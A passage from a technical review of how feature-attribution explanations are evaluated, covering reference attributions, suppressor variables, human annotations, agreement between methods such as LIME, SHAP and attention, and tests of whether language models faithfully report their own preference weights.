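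For example, suppose the target is A + B and the model's output is C + D. All four features have the same variance. A and C have a correlation of 0.95, as do B and D, and the two pairs are independent of each other. The model's output then has a correlation of 0.95 with the target, so it explains about 90% of the target's variance. The reference is (1, 1, 0, 0), but the correct attribution for this model is (0, 0, 1, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0 with the reference. A method that wrongly returned (1, 1, 0, 0) would score 1.

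Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer described this problem for graph neural networks in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). These networks make predictions about graphs such as molecules, in which the atoms are nodes and the bonds are links. In a common test, a program plants a small pattern shaped like a house in a random graph, and a good explanation is supposed to highlight the house. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises the ways in which, according to Faber and colleagues, such comparisons can mislead:

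- The network may learn a default answer. If one class contains pattern A and the other contains pattern B, the network can look only for B and choose the first class whenever B is missing. Pattern A then plays no part in the prediction.
- Part of the pattern may be enough. A house is a square with a triangle on top, and a network that detects the triangle may not need the square.
- A trivial explanation, such as highlighting a node's nearest neighbours, may match the reference without describing the network.
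- The network may be badly trained, or its architecture may force it to use parts of the graph outside the pattern.

Amara and colleagues later confirmed that trivial explanations do well on the usual artificial graphs. Simple baselines such as PageRank, which ranks nodes by their links and ignores the neural network, almost always beat the specialised methods there. Faber and colleagues still recommend artificial data and built three new benchmarks to avoid these problems. None of the methods they tested did well on all three.

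### Can a data generator guarantee the reference?

Agarwal and colleagues responded to this critique with SynthGauss, a generator designed so that accurate models use the features in the reference. By default it makes ten well-separated clusters of points with 20 features, which are independent and normally distributed within each cluster. For each cluster it picks a random set of features (five on average) and random weights, which together determine the labels in that cluster. The chosen set is the reference for every point in the cluster.

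They also offer a theorem that if the features are independent, the clusters are far apart and each cluster has a unique reference, then the most accurate model trained on the data follows the reference in every cluster. Their proof is by contradiction. They suppose that the most accurate model has different top features from the labelling rule, and assert that a model with the right top features would be more accurate.

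That assertion can be false. Suppose two independent features are each -1 or 1, and the label is the sign of 2·x1 + x2. The first term always outweighs the second, so a model that uses only x1 gets every label right, even though the labelling rule also includes x2. Something similar can happen with continuous features. If nearly all points in a cluster have the same label, a model can be almost perfectly accurate there by predicting that label for every point.

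SynthGauss also doesn't fully satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because its features are independent only within a cluster. In the first cluster, feature 1 is around 6 and the others are around 0. In the second, feature 2 is around 6. A high value of feature 1 therefore shows which cluster a point belongs to, and so which rule applies. An accurate model may need feature 1 to identify the cluster even when the cluster's reference leaves it out, which happens three times in four. A method that measures contributions from a baseline of zeros could then correctly give feature 1 a large score and get a lower agreement score as a result.

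Besides, the theorem covers only the most accurate model. OpenXAI's logistic regression classifies 82% of its artificial data correctly, and its neural network 90%. The logistic regression has one set of weights for the whole dataset, so it can't follow ten different rules. (OpenXAI's published scores for logistic regressions avoid this problem by using the model's coefficients as the reference.)

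Changing the labels of real data can link the reference more firmly to the model. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), researchers altered the articles (words such as "the") in reviews and reassigned the labels, so that some articles predicted the label and other, very similar ones did not. The models were over 97% accurate. If nothing else in the text predicted the new labels, the models must have used the predictive articles.

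But high accuracy doesn't show that a model ignores everything else. On one of two such datasets, the model's attention (the weights a network gives to words as it combines them) was sometimes higher than random on the unpredictive articles. Attention may be a poor explanation, or the model may have processed those words, and comparing attention with the reference doesn't show which.

### A useful feature that says nothing about the label

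Even an ideal model may not match a reference taken from the data. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses an example from a 2014 paper by Haufe and others. The label z is -1 or 1. One feature is the label plus noise, x1 = z + η, and the other is the noise alone, x2 = η.

On its own, x2 is useless for prediction because it is independent of the label. But subtracting it from x1 leaves z, so a linear model with weights (1, -1) is always right. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best model without x2 is right only 84% of the time.

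Statisticians call a feature like x2 a suppressor variable. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model may need a patient's age to judge whether a reading is unusual.

A reference based on the data marks only x1, so it is (1, 0). Its cosine similarity with the model's own weights is 1/√2, or 0.71. If the evaluator takes absolute values, an explanation that treats all features alike gets the same score. The score also depends on units. Measuring x2 in units ten times as large makes its ideal weight -10, and the similarity falls to 0.10.

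Contributions can agree even less with the reference. If the label is 1 and the noise is -1, the input is (0, -1). With a baseline of zeros, the contributions are (0, 1), so the suppressor gets all the credit and the similarity with the reference is 0.

Wilming and colleagues derived the scores that common methods give on a more general version of this example. Gradients, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and permutation importance all give the suppressor a nonzero score. Pattern, a method from the 2014 paper, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output and gives the suppressor zero. Here the output is z, which has covariance 1 with x1 and 0 with x2, so Pattern returns (1, 0) and agrees perfectly with the reference.

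### Which reference is right?

The weights and Pattern describe different changes. If the noise itself rises by one, both features rise by one and the output stays the same. If someone raises only the x2 entry by one, the output falls by one.

Haufe and colleagues argue that an explanation should give importance only to features that are statistically associated with the label, because people use explanations to draw conclusions about the world. Doctors use them to check whether a diagnosis rests on signs of the disease, and scientists use them to look for new associations. A high score for a suppressor would mislead both. It could also mislead a regulator who finds that a hiring model gives weight to sex. The model may be using a link between sex and work performance, or it may be removing the influence of sex from another feature, and the weight alone doesn't show which.

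*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right attribution depends on the question. An applicant wants to know why the model made its decision, so the explanation should be true to the model. A scientist trying to discover which genes matter needs one that is true to the data. The paper compares two versions of SHAP. The interventional version varies the unrevealed features independently of the revealed ones, while the observational version gives them values that are likely given the revealed ones. In an experiment on gene activity with a sparse linear model, the observational version found more of the true features.

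But being "true to the data" in this sense doesn't solve the suppressor problem. Wilming and colleagues show that observational SHAP also gives x2 a nonzero score. Once x1 is known, revealing x2 removes the remaining uncertainty about z and so changes the expected output.

The association rule also has a weakness, because it ignores interactions between features. Suppose two independent features are each -1 or 1, and the label is their product. Neither feature alone is associated with the label, so the rule would give neither any importance, although together they determine it. Wilming and colleagues call their definition tentative and leave such interactions to future work.

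Haufe and colleagues accept that an explanation can be correct in several senses, and give the example of a developer who wants to remove the inputs that a model doesn't use. In the noise example, a developer who trusted the attribution (1, 0) would delete x2, and accuracy would fall from 100% to 84% even after retraining. Because the model uses x2, its weights are a better reference for faithfulness than (1, 0), which describes the data rather than the model.

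The same distinction applies to benchmark results. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports that many popular methods do poorly when suppressors are present. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends Pattern to nonlinear models. Its method, PatternLocal, starts from a local linear approximation such as LIME's and converts the weights into a pattern. On the XAI-TRIS benchmark, it beat other methods and gave fewer false positives. This helps someone looking for informative features, but a false positive here is a feature unrelated to the label, and the model may well be using it.

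### References from people

Human annotations record what people consider relevant, so agreement with them measures plausibility directly. For the ERASER benchmark, DeYoung and colleagues (2020) collected texts in which annotators had marked the passages that justify each label. For images, the annotation is often a box or outline around an object. Das and colleagues (2016) gave people a blurred picture and a question about it, and recorded which regions they sharpened to answer it.

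In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan use human references to evaluate models. For each image, they check whether the attribution's highest-scoring pixel lies inside the region that matters to people, and they average the results over the dataset. They also measure how much that region overlaps with the region the attribution highlights, using the Jaccard index, usually called intersection over union for images.

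One experiment used images of handwritten digits with a small coloured square added to the corner. One network was trained on images in which each digit had its own square colour, and another on images in which the colours were random. The attributions were gradients.

| Network's training data | Accuracy, matching colours | Accuracy, random colours | Top pixel in the digit | Top pixel in the square |
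|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching colours | 99.6% | 46.1% | 4.8% | 93.7% |
| Random colours | 98.1% | 98.1% | 69.9% | 0.0% |

The first network relied on the colour, since its accuracy fell by more than half when the colours became random. Its gradients pointed at the square, which covers only about 3% of the image, so they probably showed what the network was using. Yet they agreed with the human reference in only 4.8% of cases. A method that highlighted the digit whatever the network did would have scored 100% without revealing that the network relied on the colour.

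A shortcut can also lie inside the marked region. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises apples only by their red colour. A correct attribution would fall on the apple and match the annotation, even though the model would fail on green apples. A model can also legitimately use pixels outside the region. Haufe and colleagues mention lighting as a possible suppressor in images, and a model might use the background to correct for it.

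The score also depends on which region the annotators mark. Bang and colleagues trained three networks to recognise smiles in photographs of celebrities, and all three were 92% or 93% accurate. The pixel ranked most important was in the mouth in 84% of photographs for one network, 39% for another and 0.2% for the third, which relied more on the nose. If the annotators had marked the skin of the whole face instead, the third network would have scored over 99.9%. People can recognise a smile from the cheeks and eyes, so the mouth is not obviously the right reference.

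### Is the explanation or the model at fault?

Low scores against a human reference are subject to the blame problem, which Akhavan Rahnama finds in every type of evaluation he reviews except comparisons with interpretable models. High scores are also ambiguous, as the table of expected scores shows.

| | Correct explanation | Explanation that always highlights the marked features | Random explanation |
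|---|---|---|---|
| Model uses the marked features | High | High | Low |
| Model uses a shortcut elsewhere | Low | High | Low |

Some misleading explanations are deliberate. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, discuss fairwashing, an attack in which someone builds a model that discriminates on real inputs but behaves differently on unrealistic ones. Methods such as LIME query the model on artificial inputs, so they can miss the discrimination. If the reference contains only legitimate features such as income, the false explanation will get a high score.

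The table also suggests a use for human references. An evaluator who has established by other means that an explanation method is faithful can use the score to check whether a model reasons as people want, because the score of a correct explanation depends on the model.

Bang and colleagues illustrate this with a smile classifier trained on photographs in which black-haired people were usually smiling and blond people usually weren't. The classifier was 93.6% accurate on test data with a similar bias, but the top-ranked pixel was never in the mouth. For a classifier trained on balanced data, that pixel was in the mouth in 26.3% of photographs. A developer could notice the problem without suspecting hair colour in advance. The biased classifier's accuracy on the two rare combinations of hair colour and expression, only 15% and 47%, then confirmed it.

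Bang and colleagues acknowledge that attribution methods can mislead, but argue that averaging over many decisions makes up for occasional mistakes. Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors, though, and the scores depend heavily on the attribution method. When they scored 195 image classifiers with gradients, average overlap with the annotated boxes ranged from 0 to 0.2. With Grad-CAM, which they could apply to 150 of the models, it ranged from 0.1 to 0.6.

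Transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, also scored lower than convolutional networks. Bang and colleagues attribute this to transformers' gradients, which often form rectangular blocks, and warn against comparing scores across the two architectures. A developer who compared them anyway might reject a good transformer because of a quirk in the explanation method.

Bang and colleagues also found no correlation between the classifiers' agreement scores and how well they learned a second set of image categories from one example each. They had expected that classifiers with high agreement might adapt better to a new task.

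### One reference for many models

Equally accurate models can use different features, and Rawal and colleagues object that a fixed reference hides these differences. Using the same reference for every model rewards a method for giving the same explanation for every model. They propose model relativism, the principle that an evaluation should favour different explanations for models that work differently.

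This objection is much stronger against references based on the data or on human judgement than against a linear model's weights, because the weights at least change when the model changes.

For example, if the mouth were the reference for the three smile classifiers, a method that highlighted the mouth in every photograph would get a perfect score for all three. It would beat Grad-CAM, whose maps showed that the classifiers relied on different parts of the face. Someone who chose an explanation method by this score would therefore pick the one that hides the difference.

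But the same reference is informative when the evaluator uses one explanation method to compare several models, as Bang and colleagues did. Their scores of 84%, 39% and 0.2% show that the three classifiers differ, provided that Grad-CAM describes each of them correctly. A fixed reference is therefore more useful for comparing models when the explanation method is already trusted than for deciding which method to trust.

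## What does agreement between two explanation methods show?

Agreement between two explanation methods shows that they compute similar things on the model being explained. It is evidence of faithfulness if the methods would probably have made different mistakes, or if one of them computes exactly the quantity that the other estimates. Many pairs of popular methods meet neither condition, because they use the same gradients, baselines or artificial inputs.

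Comparing methods is popular partly because it requires no known model, artificial data or annotators. A catalogue of evaluation techniques by DFKI, a German AI research centre, describes two versions. In one, a trusted method such as SHAP serves as the reference. In the other, evaluators compare several methods and take high agreement as a sign that the methods have converged on a reliable explanation.

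### When is another method a fair reference?

A slow, exact method is a fair reference for a fast approximation of the same quantity. For a dataset with seven features, Krishna and colleagues could calculate exact Shapley values, because there are only 2⁷ = 128 sets of features to reveal. If a faster method for estimating these values gives different scores, the difference is an error in the estimate.

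Researchers use this kind of test on tools for studying the inside of neural networks. Activation patching replaces an internal activation a with its value from another run, a + δ, and measures the change in an output M. This is slow because every component needs its own run. Attribution patching estimates the change as the gradient of M times δ. If M(a) = 4a - a², a = 1 and δ = 1, the true change is 1, but the gradient is 2, so the estimate is 2. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) corrects the estimate by adding half the curvature times δ². The curvature is -2, so the correction is -1 and the new estimate is 1, which matches the true change.

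The fast scores can be poor estimates of the slow ones. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports an R² of 0.27 between them. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.53, which the paper presents as a sign that attribution patching makes effects look twice as large as they are. But an R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so the slope would be 0.52 even if both sets of scores had the same spread. The slope may therefore reflect random error instead of exaggeration.

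Results also vary between models. In the robot-control model π0.5, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.09, which was not significant. The type of input change that attribution patching predicted would have the largest positive effect had a negative effect. *AtP* (2024) identifies two reasons why attribution patching misses important components, and proposes a fix for each. Attention can level off, and positive and negative effects can cancel out.

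Agreement between independent methods is also evidence that both are right. Suppose two methods each name the most important of 20 features correctly 60% of the time, and otherwise name one of the other 19 at random. Both name the right feature in 36% of cases and the same wrong one in 0.8%, so when they agree, they are right 98% of the time. But if the second method always repeats the first one's mistakes, they always agree and are right only 60% of the time.

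The same limit applies to averaging. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) shows that the average of several attributions has a smaller squared error than the attributions typically have. Suppose three methods give a feature scores of 3, 4 and 5. If the true score is 4, their mean squared error is 2/3 and the squared error of their average is 0. If the true score is 10, the two errors are 36⅔ and 36. In both cases averaging reduces the squared error by 2/3, which is the variance of the three scores. Averaging removes only the error that comes from differences between the methods, so any error they share remains. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) therefore takes a sounder approach by using measures of robustness and faithfulness to choose the weights in the average.

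### What can a proxy guarantee?

Suppose an attribution has a cosine similarity of q with a proxy reference, and the proxy has a similarity of p with the truth. At worst the two angles add, and at best they partly or wholly cancel. From this, Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, derives the possible range for the similarity between the attribution and the truth:

pq ± √((1 - p²)(1 - q²))

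| Attribution and proxy (q) | Proxy and truth (p) | Lowest possible | Product pq | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | -0.02 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The guarantee falls quickly, and the lowest possible value is positive only if p² + q² is greater than 1.

The worst case requires the proxy to lie exactly between the attribution and the truth. If there are many features and the attribution's differences from the proxy are unrelated to the proxy's errors, the attribution's similarity to the truth will be close to the product of the other two similarities. In the first row, 0.81 is then a better guess than 0.62.

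The last row shows that an attribution that matches a bad proxy almost perfectly is about as bad as the proxy. Evaluators usually know q but not p, so they can't calculate the guarantee unless they have tested the proxy on similar models whose correct attributions they know.

Disagreement, by contrast, guarantees that at least one attribution is inaccurate, even without p. If two attributions are at right angles, at least one is 45° or more from the truth, so its similarity with the truth is at most 0.71. This assumes that both are meant to measure the same thing. The small model's sensitivities and contributions in the first section had a similarity of -0.12, but both were correct because they measure different things.

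These bounds also hold for Pearson and Spearman correlations. *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (2012) converts both correlations to angles in the same way.

### The attention debate

The best-known dispute about agreement between methods concerns attention weights, which many researchers had presented as explanations. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that faithful attention weights should correlate with other measures of importance. They compared attention with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when a word is removed.

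For networks that process each text in both directions (BiLSTMs), the average Kendall's τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across tasks and classes, and between attention and leave-one-out scores from 0.05 to 0.44. Gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention. In simpler networks that process each word separately, attention and gradients correlated at 0.48 to 0.84.

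The higher figures result partly from how the scores are calculated. The simple network multiplies each word's vector by its attention weight and adds up the results. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they calculated gradients, so each word's gradient contains its attention weight as a factor. In a BiLSTM, each vector also carries information about neighbouring words, so the weight on one position applies to that information too. Low agreement could therefore mean that attention measures something different from the other methods. Jain and Wallace say that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not ground truth, and that how high the correlation should be is subjective.

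They also looked for different attention weights that gave the same prediction. In one negative film review, the model attended mainly to "waste". Moving the attention to "was" left the output at 0.01. They concluded that attention could not show which word was responsible.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to this second experiment. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding another explanation does not make the first one false.

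Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the models needed attention. On a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts, a model with equal weights on all positions had an F1 score of 0.934, compared with 0.942 for learned attention. This task had also produced the lowest correlations between attention weights and gradients. If the weights hardly affect the model's performance, their disagreement with gradients is weak evidence about attention in models that need it.

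In another test, they trained a simple network that sees each word without its context, and gave it attention weights from a BiLSTM. On film reviews, the simple network's F1 score was 0.905 with these weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently while making the same predictions. The original weights evidently contain useful information about words. This doesn't show that the weights explain the BiLSTM's predictions, since a list of words that usually matter for the task could help the simple network just as much.

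A more direct test is to change the attention weights and see what happens to the prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, did this and found that changing large weights sometimes had a large effect, but that gradients often predicted the effects better. This is stronger evidence against attention as an explanation than a low correlation with gradients, because the reference is the model's behaviour.

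### How often do methods disagree?

Later papers often cited higher agreement with established methods as evidence that a new kind of attention was more faithful. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the established methods agreed with one another. It compared LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT (which passes differences from a baseline back through the network) and two SHAP variants on five text datasets. The average Kendall's τ was 0.43 for a BiLSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small transformer.

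Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using agreement to evaluate explanations unless they know the true ranking. The low correlations alone do not justify this, because they would also be low if agreement were a good measure and most of the methods were bad. Their better, theoretical argument is that a method can disagree with the reference without being wrong, because several rankings may be equally faithful. For example, two words may together create a contradiction, with neither more important than the other.

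Krishna and colleagues found that explanation methods disagreed on tabular, text and image data. On tabular data, gradient saliency agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but each method in the first pair disagreed strongly with each in the second. Much of this disagreement is probably because the first pair measures how sensitive the output is to each feature, while the second measures how much each feature contributes to the output.

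For images, the rank correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that samples sets of features) was 0.90. Both methods scored large image regions. The rank correlation was 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in 7%. The most common reasons were the method's theory or publication date (33%) and whether the explanation matched intuition (32%). Choosing by intuition favors plausible explanations, so it could make a biased model look better than it is.

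Fourteen participants said they had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five described no way of resolving the conflict. Only two suggested measuring faithfulness. The paper's widely quoted finding that 86% of people used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do comes from these 14 answers.

### Why do methods agree without being right?

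Some methods agree because they are nearly the same calculation. Neely and colleagues left comparisons between a method and its own SHAP variant out of their averages for this reason. In the BiLSTM on film reviews, Integrated Gradients had a τ of 0.94 with the SHAP variant built on it, but only 0.65 with LIME. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, group methods by what they measure and argue that these differences explain most disagreement.

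Two explanation methods that rely on the same gradients can make the same mistakes. In the first section's example of a function that levels off, gradient saliency and gradient times input agreed perfectly, but both missed the feature's effect.

Two methods are also more likely to agree on a feature's importance if they use the same baseline, because contributions depend on the baseline. This is true even if that baseline is a bad choice for the user's question.

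LIME and KernelSHAP both query the model on inputs with some features switched off. For images, these inputs contain blanked-out regions that the model may not have been trained on. If its outputs for these images are unusual, both explanations will be wrong in similar ways, so their correlation of 0.90 is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that eight popular methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, all fit a simple function to the model near an input. They differ only in the neighbourhood of inputs they use and how they measure the fit's error. The paper also proves that no single method can fit well in every neighbourhood. Two methods may therefore agree because they use the same neighbourhood, or disagree even though each describes its own neighbourhood correctly.

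Developers can also train a model so that explanation methods agree more about it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) does this by making the amount of disagreement an adjustable part of training. The methods then agree more because the model has changed, so their agreement is no longer an independent check.

### A test on features inside GPT-2

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared agreement between methods with the effects of interventions. They used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features from layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's internal activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

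Two probes predicted from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive. One was a logistic regression with 76% accuracy, and the other was a small neural network with 74% accuracy that used 116 of the features. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input (measured from a baseline) were each used to explain both probes, and the scores were averaged over 2,000 sentences. The three methods are mathematically identical for the logistic regression, but for the neural network, the sizes of their scores had Spearman correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 between methods.

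Xie and Al-Moubayed then raised each of the 116 features, one at a time, at the last position in the sentence and measured how much this changed GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table shows how well the scores predicted the size and direction of these changes. Asterisks mark results that remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Probe | Scores | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
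|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input | 0.26* | -0.05 |
| Logistic regression | Weights | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.28* | -0.16 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.28* | -0.05 |
| Neural network | Gradient times input | 0.20 | -0.03 |
| Neural network | Strength of connections from the feature | -0.01 | No sign to compare |

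Four of the 11 distinct results survived. The paper counts six of 15 because it counts the three identical methods separately. When Xie and Al-Moubayed changed the features at every position in the sentence, none of the neural network's results survived. None survived for either probe when they repeated the test on ten random samples of 20 features, but samples that small would usually miss a correlation of 0.26, which was the average correlation with effect size for SHAP on the logistic regression across the ten samples.

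Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence of causal faithfulness. Their results fit this conclusion, but they are a weaker test of the methods because the attributions explain the probe, while the interventions measure GPT-2. SHAP calculates the contributions in a logistic regression exactly, so its failure in this test may mean only that the probe uses information that GPT-2 doesn't use in the same way.

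The averaging also makes the signs of the scores nearly random. For the logistic regression, a feature's average score is its weight times the difference between its mean in the 2,000 test sentences and its mean in 100 baseline sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same dataset, so the difference is mostly sampling error. This could explain why the averaged scores failed to predict direction while the plain weights reached 0.41. The three methods also used the same 100 baseline sentences, so shared sampling error may have raised the agreement between them.

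Scores for individual sentences avoid this problem. Among the features active in a sentence, they predicted the direction of effects better than the averaged scores did, but their correlations were only 0.14 for the logistic regression and 0.09 for the neural network.

The last experiment used 100 pairs of sentences that differed by a known edit. Some edits deleted the only emotional word in a sentence, and others added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral one. GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction for 77% of deletions and 70% of insertions. Xie and Al-Moubayed then checked whether SHAP gave higher scores to features whose activation had changed than to randomly chosen ones. Chance would give an AUC of 0.5, and the AUC was 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions.

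They suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect. Position may matter too, because the inserted clause was at the end of the sentence, where they read the features, while a deleted word could be anywhere. The success on insertions doesn't show that SHAP explained the individual sentences, because averaged SHAP scores, which are the same for every sentence, got the same 0.792. The study covers one small model, one layer and one task, and the pattern may differ elsewhere.

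## Can a language model's account of its own reasons be scored this way?

Researchers can score a language model's account of its reasons like any other attribution once they turn it into a vector. One way is to ask the model for numbers, such as the weight it gave to a flat's size and to its noise level. If the model explains itself in prose, researchers can count how often it mentions each factor, or measure how much each input word influenced the explanation. Numeric reports give the clearest test, because researchers can estimate the reference weights from the model's own choices. Comparing the input words that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation is a weaker test, because a faithful explanation may draw on different words.

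### Preferences that a model could not guess

A model can describe itself correctly by guessing. Most people prefer quiet flats, so a model that claims to prefer them will often be right even if it has no information about its own decisions. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to have random preferences.

Each of 100 invented choosers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, had five random weights between -100 and 100, one per attribute (floor area, ceiling height and so on). Macbeth always takes the condo with the higher weighted sum. The models trained on 50 choices by each chooser but never saw the weights.

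Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make 50 new choices for each chooser, and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind these choices. In separate conversations, they showed the models two options and asked them only how heavily they were weighting each attribute. They averaged ten of these reports per chooser. The table gives the correlations between the reported weights and the weights estimated from the choices.

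| Reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, before any training | 0.10 | -0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training to report weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New choosers, before training to report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New choosers, after training to report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first row compares the original models' reports with the trained models' choices. These correlations are close to zero, so common sense can't explain the correlations in the second row. For the third row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half of the choosers and tested them on the other half. For comparison, the highest correlation they know of in people is about 0.80.

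The last two rows test whether the training generalises to 100 choosers whose choices the models had never trained on. For these, the models used whatever preferences they already associated with, say, Jean Valjean buying cereal. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because those preferences are probably just common sense. Training may also have taught the models how to use the scale. A model that avoids noise should report a negative weight for it, but an untrained one might report 80 to mean that noise matters a lot.

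The request could also refer to either sensitivity or contribution. If two condos have equally high ceilings, ceiling height contributes nothing to the choice between them, whatever its weight. A model that correctly reported contributions would get a low score, because contributions change from pair to pair and would largely cancel out when averaged.

Training the models on choices may have taught them to make those choices and, as a side effect, to describe themselves in a way that matches. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected.

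### Intended, used and reported weights

These experiments involve three vectors: the weights the researchers intended the model to learn, the weights it uses in its choices, and the weights it reports.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Intended and used | Did the training work? |
| Used and reported | Is the report faithful? |
| Intended and reported | Does the report match what the training was meant to teach? |

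Suppose training is meant to make a model choose by ceiling height, but the model learns to choose by floor area. If it then reports that it chooses by ceiling height, the report matches the intended weights but misdescribes the model. Only comparing the reported weights with the weights the model uses would reveal the error.

The other comparisons are poor substitutes. For GPT-4o, the used weights correlated at 0.84 with the intended weights and 0.54 with the reported ones. The correlation between intended and reported weights could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.91, by the formula for proxy references in the previous section.

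The difference between the intended weights and the weights the models actually used also affects the results after the models were trained to report their weights. Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on the intended weights, then scored their reports against the weights they used. A version of GPT-4o that reported the intended weights perfectly would have scored only about 0.84, so 0.74 is closer to the best achievable result than it looks.

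### Accurate choices before accurate reports

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a family of open models whose internals anyone can inspect. They trained the models only on choices, using low-rank adapters, which add a small set of weights to a model and leave its original weights fixed. The table shows the average correlations for the largest model (32 billion parameters) at two points in training.

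| Checkpoint | Intended and used weights | Used and reported weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At the earlier checkpoint, the model had mostly learned the preferences but could not report them. Each figure is an average over 100 characters. The averaging matters because, with only five attributes, a random report's correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.5. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also learned to choose well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation for this.

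Because correlation ignores the zero point, a report could also score 1 while giving the model's strongest dislike a weight of zero.

Atkinson and colleagues then removed the adapter layer by layer to find what had changed inside the model. The results suggested that the later checkpoint stores preferences five or six layers earlier. In a 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers produced much more faithful reports than training all of them. Training only later layers didn't help. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for its existing language machinery to use.

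### Can one cosine identify a faithful model?

A model's self-report can be accurate without having the same cause as the behaviour it describes. For example, the model might have learned its choices and its self-description separately. Atkinson and colleagues call a report grounded if it arises from the process it describes, and they tested for this by measuring the cosine similarity between two sets of internal attributions.

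Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on one new character. In each pair, the adapter on top of the later checkpoint reported faithfully (a correlation above 0.9) and the one on top of the earlier checkpoint did not (below 0.3), though both made accurate choices. They used a form of attribution patching to score how much each part of the adapter mattered for deciding and for reporting. They then computed the cosine between the two vectors of scores, which doesn't require anyone to read the report.

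The cosine averaged 0.34 (standard deviation 0.26) in the faithful models and 0.08 (standard deviation 0.10) in the unfaithful ones. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.16 to 0.36, so the groups clearly differ on average.

A single score is much less conclusive. If the scores in each group are roughly normally distributed, the best cut-off is about 0.22, with 68% of faithful models and 8% of unfaithful ones scoring above it. This cut-off would classify about 80% of models correctly if the groups were equally large. If only one model in ten were faithful, just under half of the models above the cut-off would be faithful. Atkinson and colleagues say their method separates groups, not individual models, but they also call a high cosine sufficient evidence of faithfulness. That claim seems too strong unless the cosine is well above 0.22.

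The 32 pairs are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. Every faithful model was built on one checkpoint and every unfaithful model on the other, so some other difference between the checkpoints could have caused the gap. Atkinson and colleagues also compared 100 characters within the earlier checkpoint, which avoids this problem. The cosine's correlation with faithfulness there was only 0.197 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.375).

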